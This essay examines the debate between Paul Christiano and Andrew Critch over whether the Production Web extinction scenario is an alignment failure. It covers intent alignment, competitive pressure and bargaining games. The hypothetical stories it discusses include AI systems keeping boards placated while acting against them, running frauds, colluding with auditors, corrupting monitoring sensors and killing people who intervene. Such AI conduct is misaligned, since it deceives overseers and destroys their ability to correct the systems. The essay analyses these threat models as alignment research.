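# Christiano and Critch on whether the Production Web is an alignment failure

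## The Production Web stories and the dispute behind them (2020 to March 2021)

The Production Web is a scenario in which humans lose control of automated companies, which trade mostly with one another and use up what people need to live. Andrew Critch published several versions of it on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and Paul Christiano disputed in the comments what the stories illustrate. They disagree about whether such a catastrophe could happen even if every AI system involved were trying to do what its owners want, or whether the stories depend on individual systems failing to try.

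Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley and had spent two years writing about how AI might lead to human extinction. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he did foundational work there on training models from human feedback. He left early in 2021 to start a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

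### Alignment and delegation

Christiano uses "alignment" in the narrow sense he set out in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This is now usually called intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, is still aligned. An aligned system could also miss a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine or what "what H wants" means for a person. He kept it anyway, and gave much the same account in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

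An AI system's principal is the person or group it acts for. For a company's software, that would be the board or the shareholders. Single-single alignment means aligning one AI system with one principal.

That way of counting comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of twenty-nine research directions. They describe the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. The number of human stakeholders comes first and the number of AI systems second, so in single/single delegation one stakeholder relies on one system, and in multi/multi delegation several stakeholders rely on several systems that interact. A "single" stakeholder can be an institution if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger left open when a real institution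 meets that condition, which matters because boards, shareholders and staff often want different things.

They also thought single/single delegation would not last long. Once somebody learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and rivals will try to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people could manage the many stakeholders and systems that would result. As a reason for hope, they cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing trading algorithms together caused, as a reason for concern. They advised working on multi/multi delegation in technical detail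 before the world needs the answers.

The same report has an early sketch of the Production Web. Autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions, move into mining, oil and forestry, and eventually can sustain and expand an economy without people. People then lose the bargaining power that comes from having something to trade. Critch and Krueger call such an economy "prepotent", meaning that it transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humans cannot stop it. They argue that because people need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food to live, an unstoppable transformation that nobody has steered towards human survival would probably cause human extinction.

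### The November 2020 post

A few months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten fields of AI research by how much contributions to them would help "existential safety", which means keeping AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. He separately scored how neglected each field was, based on how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought it needed. He called the scores entirely subjective.

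| Research area | Simplest setting (humans/AI systems) | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agency and decisions) | Zero/single | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4/10 | 5/10 |
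| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Critch ranked preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, joint last because companies will pay for it anyway, since they need to model customers well enough to sell them things. He also called contributions to alignment research as a whole "generally unhelpful to existential safety." Better alignment, he argued, lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He still thought the field worth studying, and he accepted that understanding one person with one machine is a sensible first step towards understanding many people with many machines.

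The high scores went to work that makes rules for AI technically feasible. A company can dismiss a demand for accountable algorithms by saying that nobody knows how to build them, but that excuse is weaker once researchers have published a method. A field could score high without involving many parties. Interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable to people, involves only one human and one machine but scored 8, partly because rival institutions could cooperate more easily if they understood each other's systems.

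Critch based the scores on a forecast he called "the alignment revolution". He expected developers who can align powerful systems with individual users to sell that ability, since hoarding it brings in no money and annoys politicians. Aligned systems would then spread widely, and society would become too fast and too complicated for people to hold the economy to account. Elsewhere in the post, he used a calculation to explain why scale worried him. Suppose AI systems take some consequential step, such as accepting a task from a human, a million times. To be even 55 percent sure that no step ends in disaster, one has to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each. This is correct if the risks are independent (0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55). But copies of one system tend to be safe or unsafe together, in which case a long run of safe steps is some evidence that the next will be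 safe. Critch worried that such evidence comes from a controlled setting and that the setting keeps changing.

Critch had seen two uses for alignment work: as a metaphor for steering technology at a global scale, and as a way to govern powerful systems built to make the world safer, which he considered close to taking over the world. Christiano replied that this skipped the standard argument, which is that AI systems may well end up trying to do things no one wants, and that this could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers are less likely to build such systems, he argued, if they can control what their systems try to do. He added that using aligned AI to make the world safer did not have to involve a takeover, since it might just help people negotiate and draft agreements.

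He also doubted that multi/multi delegation needed much separate technical work. If single-single alignment is solved, existing firms and governments can use aligned AI, and systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. He wanted to know which technique for aligning an AI with one person a firm could not also use. If society becomes too complicated to follow, AI systems could help people follow it, but making them do that properly looked to him like single-single alignment again, the very problem Critch was unexcited about. Christiano did think that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do. He just didn't think computer scientists were the best people for it. (The two also disagreed about whether more reliable AI would be safer on the day of deployment or would only bring that day forward.)

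Critch had published the Production Web by the time he replied. He wrote that giving everyone more power through aligned systems does not automatically make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. In his view, a system also has to fit into society by being transparent, visibly beneficial and visibly fair, or people will fight over what it is doing. He told Christiano that he put the "plurality" of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems having the wrong objective. He told Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the thread, that failures of the kind in his new post made up the "majority" of his probability of extinction from advanced AI. These are different claims, and he did not show how he arrived at either. He described the new stories only as "somewhat-resembling" his view.

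### Management first: version 1a

The stories are multipolar, meaning that they involve several powerful actors and no single one dominates. In version 1a of Critch's tale, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows, workflows, messages and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and even resolve some conflicts. It spreads through almost every industry, replacing managers at various levels and sometimes chief executives, and firms that hold back fall behind.

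The most automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than the rest and begin trading heavily with each other. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can soon operate with no input from companies outside the web. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

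For a while this looks like good news, with plentiful goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity." The courts don't help either, because antitrust policy in the story is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are better off than ever.

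People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

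### What versions 1b and 1c change

Version 1b starts with a coding assistant that automates software engineering jobs up to the level of chief technology officer. Some firms use it to build automated negotiators, and one of the companies later produces software that can manage. The rest follows version 1a.

In version 1c the human institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep pace with the flow of transactions, and the companies take their business there. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or become less significant. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so it never happens.

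The variants change only the order of events and who brings them about. The ending stays the same because it depends on which functions machines take over. Management and engineering both end up automated, whichever goes first. So does banking, whether new digital currencies displace the banks or the banks automate themselves. Regulators can fall behind early or late. Critch wrote all three endings, so their agreement is no evidence that a real economy would converge in this way. For that, he relies on the reader's judgment, arguing that if the stories are easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces behind them seem realistic.

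### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, meaning a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His post credits Thomas Krendl Gilbert with input on the concept. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who choose the route, may change several times without changing where everyone eats. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away from the restaurant. Critch suspects that some routes to extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough to stop them, and might be harder than changing the structure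 around it.

The analogy is imperfect because the walkers all want dinner, while nobody in the Production Web wants the outcome. Competition keeps the economy on course. Critch describes it as a control loop, a feedback process that corrects departures from a path. If a cautious company slows down, faster rivals take its business. Humans are slow producers too, so the pressure that removes inefficient firms also removes humans. Someone who spots the loop can therefore predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first. Critch did not want readers to treat RAAPs as agents with their own aims, and he did not think they were all harmful. He endorsed a proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, as a RAAP that would protect society.

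Critch says that if one of the stories came true, there would be two ways to explain it. On the agent-focused account, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being the primary cause. The natural remedy is to ensure that all the agents strongly prefer not to marginalize or exterminate people. On the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from running the world and then from existing in it. The remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level, though Critch concedes that nobody has yet worked out what that level would be, and to introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. He compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body, and calls both kinds of remedy "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary." He accepts that the agents' preferences matter but thinks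 fixing them is unlikely to be enough.

Whether the stories support that denial depends heavily on one sentence. Critch writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximizing production, but that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", tuned in the early days of the software boom to yield productive business practices. The companies' ultimate goals therefore came from training that rewarded business results, and nobody wrote them down. If the management software pursues such an objective instead of what its board wants, it is misaligned by Christiano's definition. But Critch doesn't say that it does, and software trained to yield productive business practices might still be trying to serve its board. Version 1c repeats the sentence word for word, and 1b keeps it among the details it shares with 1a. Critch varied the order of automation,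 the behavior of the banks and the response of the regulators, but none of the three versions settles whether the management software is trying to do what the board wants.

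## Are the individual machines misaligned? (April 2021)

Vanessa Kosoy thought the machines were plainly misaligned. In a comment under Critch's post, Kosoy wrote that the management assistants fail their own users and owners, which is misalignment in the usual sense and would be a problem even if only one such system existed. Kosoy saw two reasons why a world with many AI systems might need extra technical research. Systems serving different users might ruin a resource they share, as herders do when each puts too many animals on a common pasture, and better design might prevent this. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones, and Kosoy suspected the aligned ones would then need a significant head start. But the stories didn't seem to Kosoy to be about either problem.

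Critch replied that the ruined pasture was exactly what he meant. He also asked whether Kosoy had inferred that the systems were misaligned from the story's bad ending or from a bad decision by some system. He wanted an example of one decision by one agent that was clearly bad for its user, and he offered to explain how a well-aligned agent might have made it. This was a fair request, since a bad ending doesn't prove that any participant was working against its owner. Two fishing fleets, for example, can empty a sea while serving their owners faithfully. Christiano took up the question and pointed out that the stories contain few decisions by any particular system, but he still thought they strongly suggested single-single misalignment.

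### Christiano's questions

Christiano began with the sentence in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* about each company "maximizing production". He asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would have even roughly this goal. He guessed that Critch meant it as a loose description of many machines acting together. If so, he asked how the machines come to pursue a goal that none of them has. If they all ultimately want to benefit the shareholders, then at some point, which Critch had not described, either that aim disappears or the company loses control of its resources and can no longer distribute them to shareholders.

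Christiano argued that competition doesn't explain why a machine would value production for its own sake. He agreed that competitive pressure makes firms produce and save a great deal, but said it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. A firm has to produce to stay in the web, but an aligned firm would also automate fully, trade within the web and produce at close to maximum efficiency. He saw two possible causes if a machine does value production for its own sake. Someone who wanted production as a means may have delegated to a system that values it as an end, which is single-single misalignment. Or the web may have given rise to a new goal-directed process, separate from its members, which Critch would then need to describe.

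Christiano added that the argument seemed to apply equally to humans who trade with each other. They also produce a lot, and the most productive gain influence, yet he thought most of what they make ends up as things people want. Critch was less sure. He didn't think humanity had mostly lost sight of its basic goals, but he thought it was on a slippery slope, and he mentioned the many people who feel used by their employers. Christiano replied that this shows an economy serving some people better than others, which he considered an important complaint but a different one from companies failing their own shareholders.

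Another commenter doubted that companies try to benefit shareholders even now. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, and this can hurt a shareholder. The company might poison her town, exploit her as a captive customer, or destroy a competitor whose shares she also owns. This is a good reason not to treat today's firms as a model of alignment. It is weaker support for Critch's position, because an automated chief executive that raises the share price while the company's owners suffocate isn't doing what they want, whatever the charter says. Christiano later described shareholders as wanting dividends they can spend and the power to vote out a bad chief executive, as means to ends like safety and a happy life.

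Christiano also questioned the end of the story, when board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to them. Even if no firm is getting what it wants, an aligned firm should welcome human help in avoiding a catastrophe that it considers just as bad as people do. Christiano allowed that the machines might not see the danger either, but found it hard to see why they wouldn't. He also pointed out that the machines still get their factories and electricity when food and oxygen run short. He would expect an aligned system to put the same effort into providing what its owners need to stay alive.

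He could think of two ways to fill the gap. Aligned chief executives might have delegated to unaligned ones, in which case he agreed with Kosoy. Or the aligned executives might want to help people but have to spend more and more of their resources on keeping up with competitors. If so, he wanted to know what the tradeoff actually was, and why a company couldn't keep accumulating resources in much the same way and still let shareholders decide how to use them.

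### The board that stops checking

Critch's answer was close to the second. In his account, the board at first holds regular "alignment check-ins" with its automated chief executive, and its corrections keep the system closer to what the board wants. Then the board notices that these slow, bureaucratic meetings are making the company uncompetitive, so it tells the system to act without them more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board replies with something like "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their machines manage to arrange a deal. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

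This is also why nobody sits down to talk: the board has already given up that chance for speed by the time it matters. Critch called the system highly aligned because it follows the instruction to go faster, even though this means making more tradeoffs that the board wishes it didn't have to make. Companies succeed in bargaining over simple objectives such as production but fail over complicated ones such as safeguarding human values, so the machines' alignment with those values gradually falls. This decline eventually ends in the shortage of food and oxygen. Each board endorses its own part in the decline while wishing that everyone else would stop.

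The account explains why a board might give up approving decisions much better than it explains why the board would stop hearing about them. Approval is slow because the machine has to wait for a human, but a machine can send a warning and carry on working. A machine chief executive that foresaw the loss of the world's farmland could warn the board without missing a deal. Critch's answer also shifts from alignment with the board's wishes to alignment with human values in general, and a system can faithfully serve the board's wishes while acting against those values. But the board members also need oxygen, so by the last stage the system is failing them too.

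Christiano thought this system was misaligned. He called keeping a board "locally happy" (Critch's phrase) while drifting further from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He would expect this behavior if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems in charge. He compared the system to an agent that takes your property and won't return it when you ask, where you can prevent this only by checking every day, which stops the agent from acting quickly. He also compared it to an agent that behaves well only when you can check, and that understands its actions will lead to your death. He didn't think either was a borderline case. He agreed, though, that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

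Christiano also rejected Critch's description of the companies as short-sightedly maximizing profit. Profit normally means real resources that reach the shareholders, but in the story the shareholders get nothing they can use. He thought the obvious first improvement was to benefit the shareholders, before trying to reduce competition. He found it hard to reconcile this outcome for shareholders with Critch's expectation that companies would solve single-single alignment because they had every incentive to do so.

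Whether the verdict fits depends on what the chief executive knows. Christiano said that the machines in the story know they could serve their principals far better and don't care. Critch never said this about his automated chief executive. If it can't see where its decisions lead, it might still count as aligned under Christiano's 2018 definition, which allows for incompetence, although it would be odd for a machine running an industrial company not to notice the farmland disappearing. If it sees the danger and says nothing, Christiano is right. If it tells the board about the danger and the board orders it to continue because competitors won't stop, then it is doing what its principal wants under bad circumstances, and the failure belongs to the boards. Critch's account starts out like this last case, with the warning about check-ins, but resembles it less as the conversations stop.

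### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Critch thought that part of the trouble was the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to use it as a boolean, for a property that a system either has or lacks. Critch used it for a quantity, or for a process that increases the quantity, because he expected researchers to find ways of making systems more aligned but never to guarantee perfection. When Christiano said that the line about "large and opaque networks of parameters" amounted to calling the firms misaligned, Critch answered that he would have said "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to adopt Christiano's word, though he did not concede that the fault was large.

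He cared about small faults because, he wrote, it is very unsafe to treat numbers close to 1 as if they were 1. His example was that 1 to the power of one million is 1, but 0.9999 to the power of one million is nowhere near 1. It is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

This is the chance that things turn out well only if 0.9999 is the chance that a single decision is sound, the decisions are independent, nobody corrects mistakes, and one mistake is enough to ruin everything. Calling a system 99.99 percent aligned doesn't imply any of these conditions. A system with these odds makes about 100 bad decisions in a million, and most companies would be very happy with a chief executive who did that well.

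The assumption that errors are independent is as doubtful here as in Critch's 2020 calculation. If a system has a 0.9999 chance of being sound in every decision and otherwise fails in all of them, the chance of a million sound decisions is still 0.9999. Whether errors are corrected matters just as much as whether they are independent. The table keeps Critch's numbers and his independent errors, and shows what happens if someone catches a share of the errors before they do harm.

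| Share of errors caught | Errors expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 90% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In one respect the table supports Critch, because check-ins are one way to catch errors. If a single uncaught error is fatal, a board that goes from catching 99.9 percent of errors to catching 90 percent goes from probably safe to almost certain to fail. But in the Production Web, no single error is fatal. Using up the atmosphere's oxygen would take a very large number of decisions that all lean the same way, and a model of independent errors describes that kind of persistent bias badly.

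Critch did consider a way to keep using "aligned" as a yes-or-no term. There might be a "basin of convergence" around perfect alignment, where a system that starts close enough keeps moving closer, perhaps because it helps people find and fix its faults. "Aligned" could then mean "inside the basin". He doubted that the basin was wide, or that anyone could define it without referring to a system's social surroundings, including how hard other parties bargain.

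Christiano agreed with Critch that alignment comes in degrees, though he thought the reality was messier than any single number. He still thought the machines in the story were very misaligned on any scale, and he wrote that the story is risky "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned." The two disagreed about how misaligned the machines were.

### What a check-in costs

One comment attributed that disagreement to how much work a check-in takes. If one team of people can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch thought. If it takes a significant fraction of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter, who admitted having no evidence, guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay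 fairly easy but become impractical anyway because competitors were skipping them.

The longer meetings delay a company, the less competition it takes before boards give up. A delay of a couple of days matters little to a human company but is ruinous for one that closes deals in seconds. But the length of the delay doesn't determine whether the system is misaligned, because Christiano was judging what the machine does when nobody is checking. If it would let its owners die between two meetings, holding the meetings quickly doesn't make it more loyal.

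In a follow-up comment, a commenter described an approach they called "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance". If AI systems honestly pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval that is not quite what people want, society might still keep them in check for a long time with good institutions, close monitoring and less competition. The commenter understood Critch to think that this was sometimes more realistic than repairing the systems, and Christiano to think that fixing the original fault was basically always easier. The commenter took Christiano's next story as a counterexample to vigilance, since people in the story try it and it works for a while before failing completely.

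### Christiano's own stories

In part 1 of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Part 2 covers influence-seeking patterns of behavior that end in a sudden breakdown. One reader asked Critch how the Production Web differed from part 1. In both, people deploy systems whose objectives look good in the short run but later diverge from what people want, and production is one such objective. The reader suspected that Critch and Christiano had the same threat in mind, with Critch stressing the competition and Christiano the failure of intent alignment.

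Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had written a few months earlier, which he thought was similar to it in many ways. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), alignment is somewhat harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected, but the outcome is still worse than he expected. AI systems build and run factories, manage investments and design weapons. Soon people can't evaluate a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge by results, such as whether a company pays its shareholders and whether cities are unharmed in war games.

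Some early results are fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city stay cheerful. People respond sensibly by penalizing the systems for any fraud that comes to light, adding cameras, and auditing the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything humans would later recognize as trouble, and for years life gets better. But training has rewarded the systems for the absence of bad reports, and they now build and maintain the sensors. In the end they corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

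The "outer" in the title refers to the assumption that systems rewarded in training for outcomes that look good to human judges will keep exactly that as their goal. Christiano considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story. He thought there was a good chance that real systems would end up with quite different goals, in which case they would conspire against people much earlier.

In a comment on this story, Critch asked whether the failure lay in the whole ecosystem of machines or in particular ones, and if in particular ones, which and why. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned. Each one searches for plans whose results humans will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they achieve such results. None of them is trying to help people and being thwarted by the way the machines interact.

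He then listed the decisions. The Ponzi scheme and the factory go ahead although the systems understand that customers will be unhappy when they find out months later. The watchdog systems that people train to warn them will frighten or comfort them on request, but none honestly explains what is going on. The machines that build sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses for attackers who will help make things look fine. Others hack cameras and seize data centers, although people wanted happy pictures only as a sign that they were safe. He called these systems misaligned because they take actions that they can easily tell their operators don't want. People deployed them because they were useful and nobody knew how to build an equally useful aligned system.

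This is the kind of evidence that Critch had asked Kosoy for, but it comes from a different story. It shows that a catastrophe much like the Production Web can arise from misaligned machines, but not that Critch's must. Competition also contributes to the catastrophe in Christiano's story, since no country can halt its automated economy alone without accepting military irrelevance. One reader of both stories thought that each requires both poor coordination and machines with the wrong intentions, and that neither story would remain very plausible if people largely fixed either problem.

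Christiano told Critch that AI progress poses or worsens many existential risks besides intent alignment, but that intent alignment would be enough to avoid the one in the Production Web. Aligned watchdogs would explain the danger as best they could and advise on policies to prevent it. The people in charge would still have to act on the warning, though, and in Critch's story the boards know what is happening to them and carry on.

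Critch later wrote under his own post that if he had to put his view in Christiano's language of alignment, he would say that "the production web overall is misaligned with human culture", while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it "that it is allowed to continue operating." This is a weak test for the parts. Christiano's factory passes it until somebody discovers the false earnings, and so does a chief executive that keeps its board locally happy. Christiano could therefore accept Critch's statement and still call every part misaligned. Critch agreed that the failure depends on people setting too low a bar for what may continue to operate, and thought that he and Christiano might disagree about how high people would set that bar when the time came.

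## Could competition defeat well-aligned systems? (April 2021)

Critch also made an argument that didn't depend on whether his automated chief executive counts as aligned. He thought that entities that only use their resources to acquire more tend to outcompete entities that want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. A company can't reinvest what it spends on people, so companies that reinvest everything should come to own a growing share of the economy. If so, machines that serve their owners faithfully could still lose to machines that only pursue more resources. Critch expected this pressure to push reinvestment towards 100 percent, a limit he considered incompatible with human existence.

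Christiano agreed about the direction of the pressure but thought it was too weak to do anything "before the end of time", unless aligning individual systems turns out to be hard.

### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano gave the example of a person who saves 95 percent of their income while the average is 99 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, this person's share of it will have fallen by about half. His estimate of the decline is a little too high. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold and their share falls by 31 percent. If the share is instead multiplied by 95/99 each time the economy doubles, which happens about 13 times, it falls by 42 percent. Both calculations still support his point that the decline is slow. On the first assumption, the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold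 before the share halved.

The result depends much more on the savings rate than on the formula. Christiano put the global savings rate at only about 25 percent. The table uses the first assumption and keeps the average at 99 percent.

| Savings rate | Growth in own wealth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
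| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

People who kept saving at today's rate would become ten times richer but almost irrelevant. Christiano's argument therefore depends on them, or the machines investing for them, saving nearly as much as everyone else. He thought they could, because keeping everyone safe at the current standard of living would take only a small part of an economy growing that fast. He added that the amount taxes already move from high savers to low savers is far larger than the gap in his example. Countries with low taxes might gradually win out, but he expected that to be even slower.

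He also cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who compared two civilizations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and one that only wants to spread. Shulman argued that the first can travel almost as fast as the second if it puts off spending on happiness until its probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can. The probes only have to carry instructions for later, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. This works because the first civilization can create the happy lives later, but people who are already alive need food and air the whole time, so the savings example is closer to the Production Web.

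Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when several powers are building advanced AI at once and short-sighted entities that care only about power might quickly pull ahead. Christiano asked where their advantage would come from. He suggested that they might use misaligned systems because those are easier to build, save more and pay less tax, or avoid the expense of keeping the planet habitable. He doubted that any of these was Critch's view, and Critch answered that the main burden would be coordination.

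### Cultures A and B

Critch imagined two competing cultures, A and B, which both have powerful AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. A′ gradually dominates public debate in A and makes A more productive, for example by fully automating its companies, until A threatens B. By then the leaders of A have little power over A′, so B lets a similar subculture develop at home. These small advantages add up until power passes to people who don't care enough about keeping humanity alive, and eventually even they lose control.

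Critch pointed out that the members of A′ are misaligned with humanity's survival while their technology is aligned with them. This is closer to the example he needed than the Production Web was, because aligned machines do most of the damage. His last step, that the members of A′ might willfully or carelessly lose control, is less clear, because a machine trying to do what they wanted would presumably warn them if they were being careless.

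Christiano asked why A′ would gain influence in the first place, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way for them to do this will often be to invest in A′ or copy it. He argued that this spreads processes like those of A′, which can coordinate because they share the goal of gaining power, and that A′ has a reason to hide that it will take over. Christiano accepted that A′ would have an advantage by that stage, but he still wanted to know what had made it worth copying.

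Christiano had suggested one possible answer. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than the number of employees. Employees have their own aims, so a company has to monitor them, and it loses deals when one side knows more than the other. If all the workers were AI systems aligned with the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. It could also absorb other monopolies, and its divisions would then supply each other at cost. Dai thought a country might put its whole productive economy under one such AI and outcompete countries that wouldn't. Critch called the general idea, that groups with unified values might beat groups with mixed ones, "a pretty important RAAP".

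But the idea favors shared values of any kind, not just a desire for power. The company in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* gets its advantage from machines all aligned with the same person, and culture B could build such a company too. Dai's argument also leads towards a single dominant actor, while the Production Web has many.

Christiano objected that firms in the Production Web don't share values in the required sense. Each wants its own profit and influence. A firm that gave its infrastructure away would lose to one that charged for it, and two firms that wanted to share would face the same bargaining problem as anyone else. He asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China both have productive widget industries. For Critch to be right, the two industries must cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. They might share what they know about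 making widgets, but an American firm that freely helped its Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold its knowledge. The United States would also want the firm to sell it.

Critch answered that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. This is sound economics, since two monopolies that supply each other can both lose from high prices. But firms that serve their shareholders can make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to firms that have stopped serving anyone. Critch added that the parts of an institution that become good at bargaining have survived selection for speed and simplicity, so they will be less aligned with human existence than the institution was. In his account, these parts then take over the institution through moves that each look good for it, given what its rivals are doing. He gave no example from the widget industries,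 and he didn't explain why A′ pulled ahead to begin with or why speed should favor worse values. He planned to collect the main confusions in a new post.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a clear case of machines cooperating in its fast version of the Production Web. Three automated organizations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. Machines that can negotiate this could presumably also negotiate a limit on how much farmland to use. Critch's point that bargaining fails over complicated objectives might explain why people lose something subtle, such as good relationships with their children, but it doesn't explain well why they run out of oxygen, which is very easy to measure.

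In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Beren Millidge questioned whether fierce competition removes values at all. He argued that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved under competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He expected something similar among many competing AI systems, but only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. This is somewhat reassuring about how the AI systems would treat each other, but humans in the Production Web have nothing left to trade and far less power than the companies, so they don't meet the condition of roughly equal power.

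### A game between two mostly aligned machines

One commenter asked Critch whether he was thinking of cases where two AI systems are "pretty much aligned" but produce a disaster together. In the commenter's example, each system values 0.9 × (human values) + 0.1 × (control of resources), and training has taught both to play Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The disaster happens if the only equilibrium is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable.

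This example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Each machine's payoff is 0.9H + 0.1R, where H is how well things go for humanity and R is the amount of resources that machine controls. If both machines show restraint, H is 10 and each has 50 units of resources. If only one competes, H falls to 5 and that machine gets all 100 units. If both compete, H is 0 and each has 50 units. The first number in each cell is machine 1's payoff.

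| | Machine 2 restrains | Machine 2 competes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Machine 1 restrains** | 14, 14 | 4.5, 14.5 |
| **Machine 1 competes** | 14.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 |

Each machine gets 0.5 more by competing, whatever the other does. So both compete and get 5, although they could have had 14. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that all parties consider worse than another they could have agreed on.

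Christiano and Critch could both cite this game in support of their views, because it doesn't specify whether the 0.1 reflects what the owners want or only what their machines want. Suppose the owners care only about H. Each owner then wants their machine to hold back, because this raises H from 5 to 10 if the other machine also holds back, and from 0 to 5 if it competes. The machines compete only because they want resources that their owners don't care about, so they are misaligned, and aligning them prevents the disaster. But if the owners themselves want resources for their own side, the machines are perfectly aligned, and the disaster happens anyway unless somebody arranges a deal.

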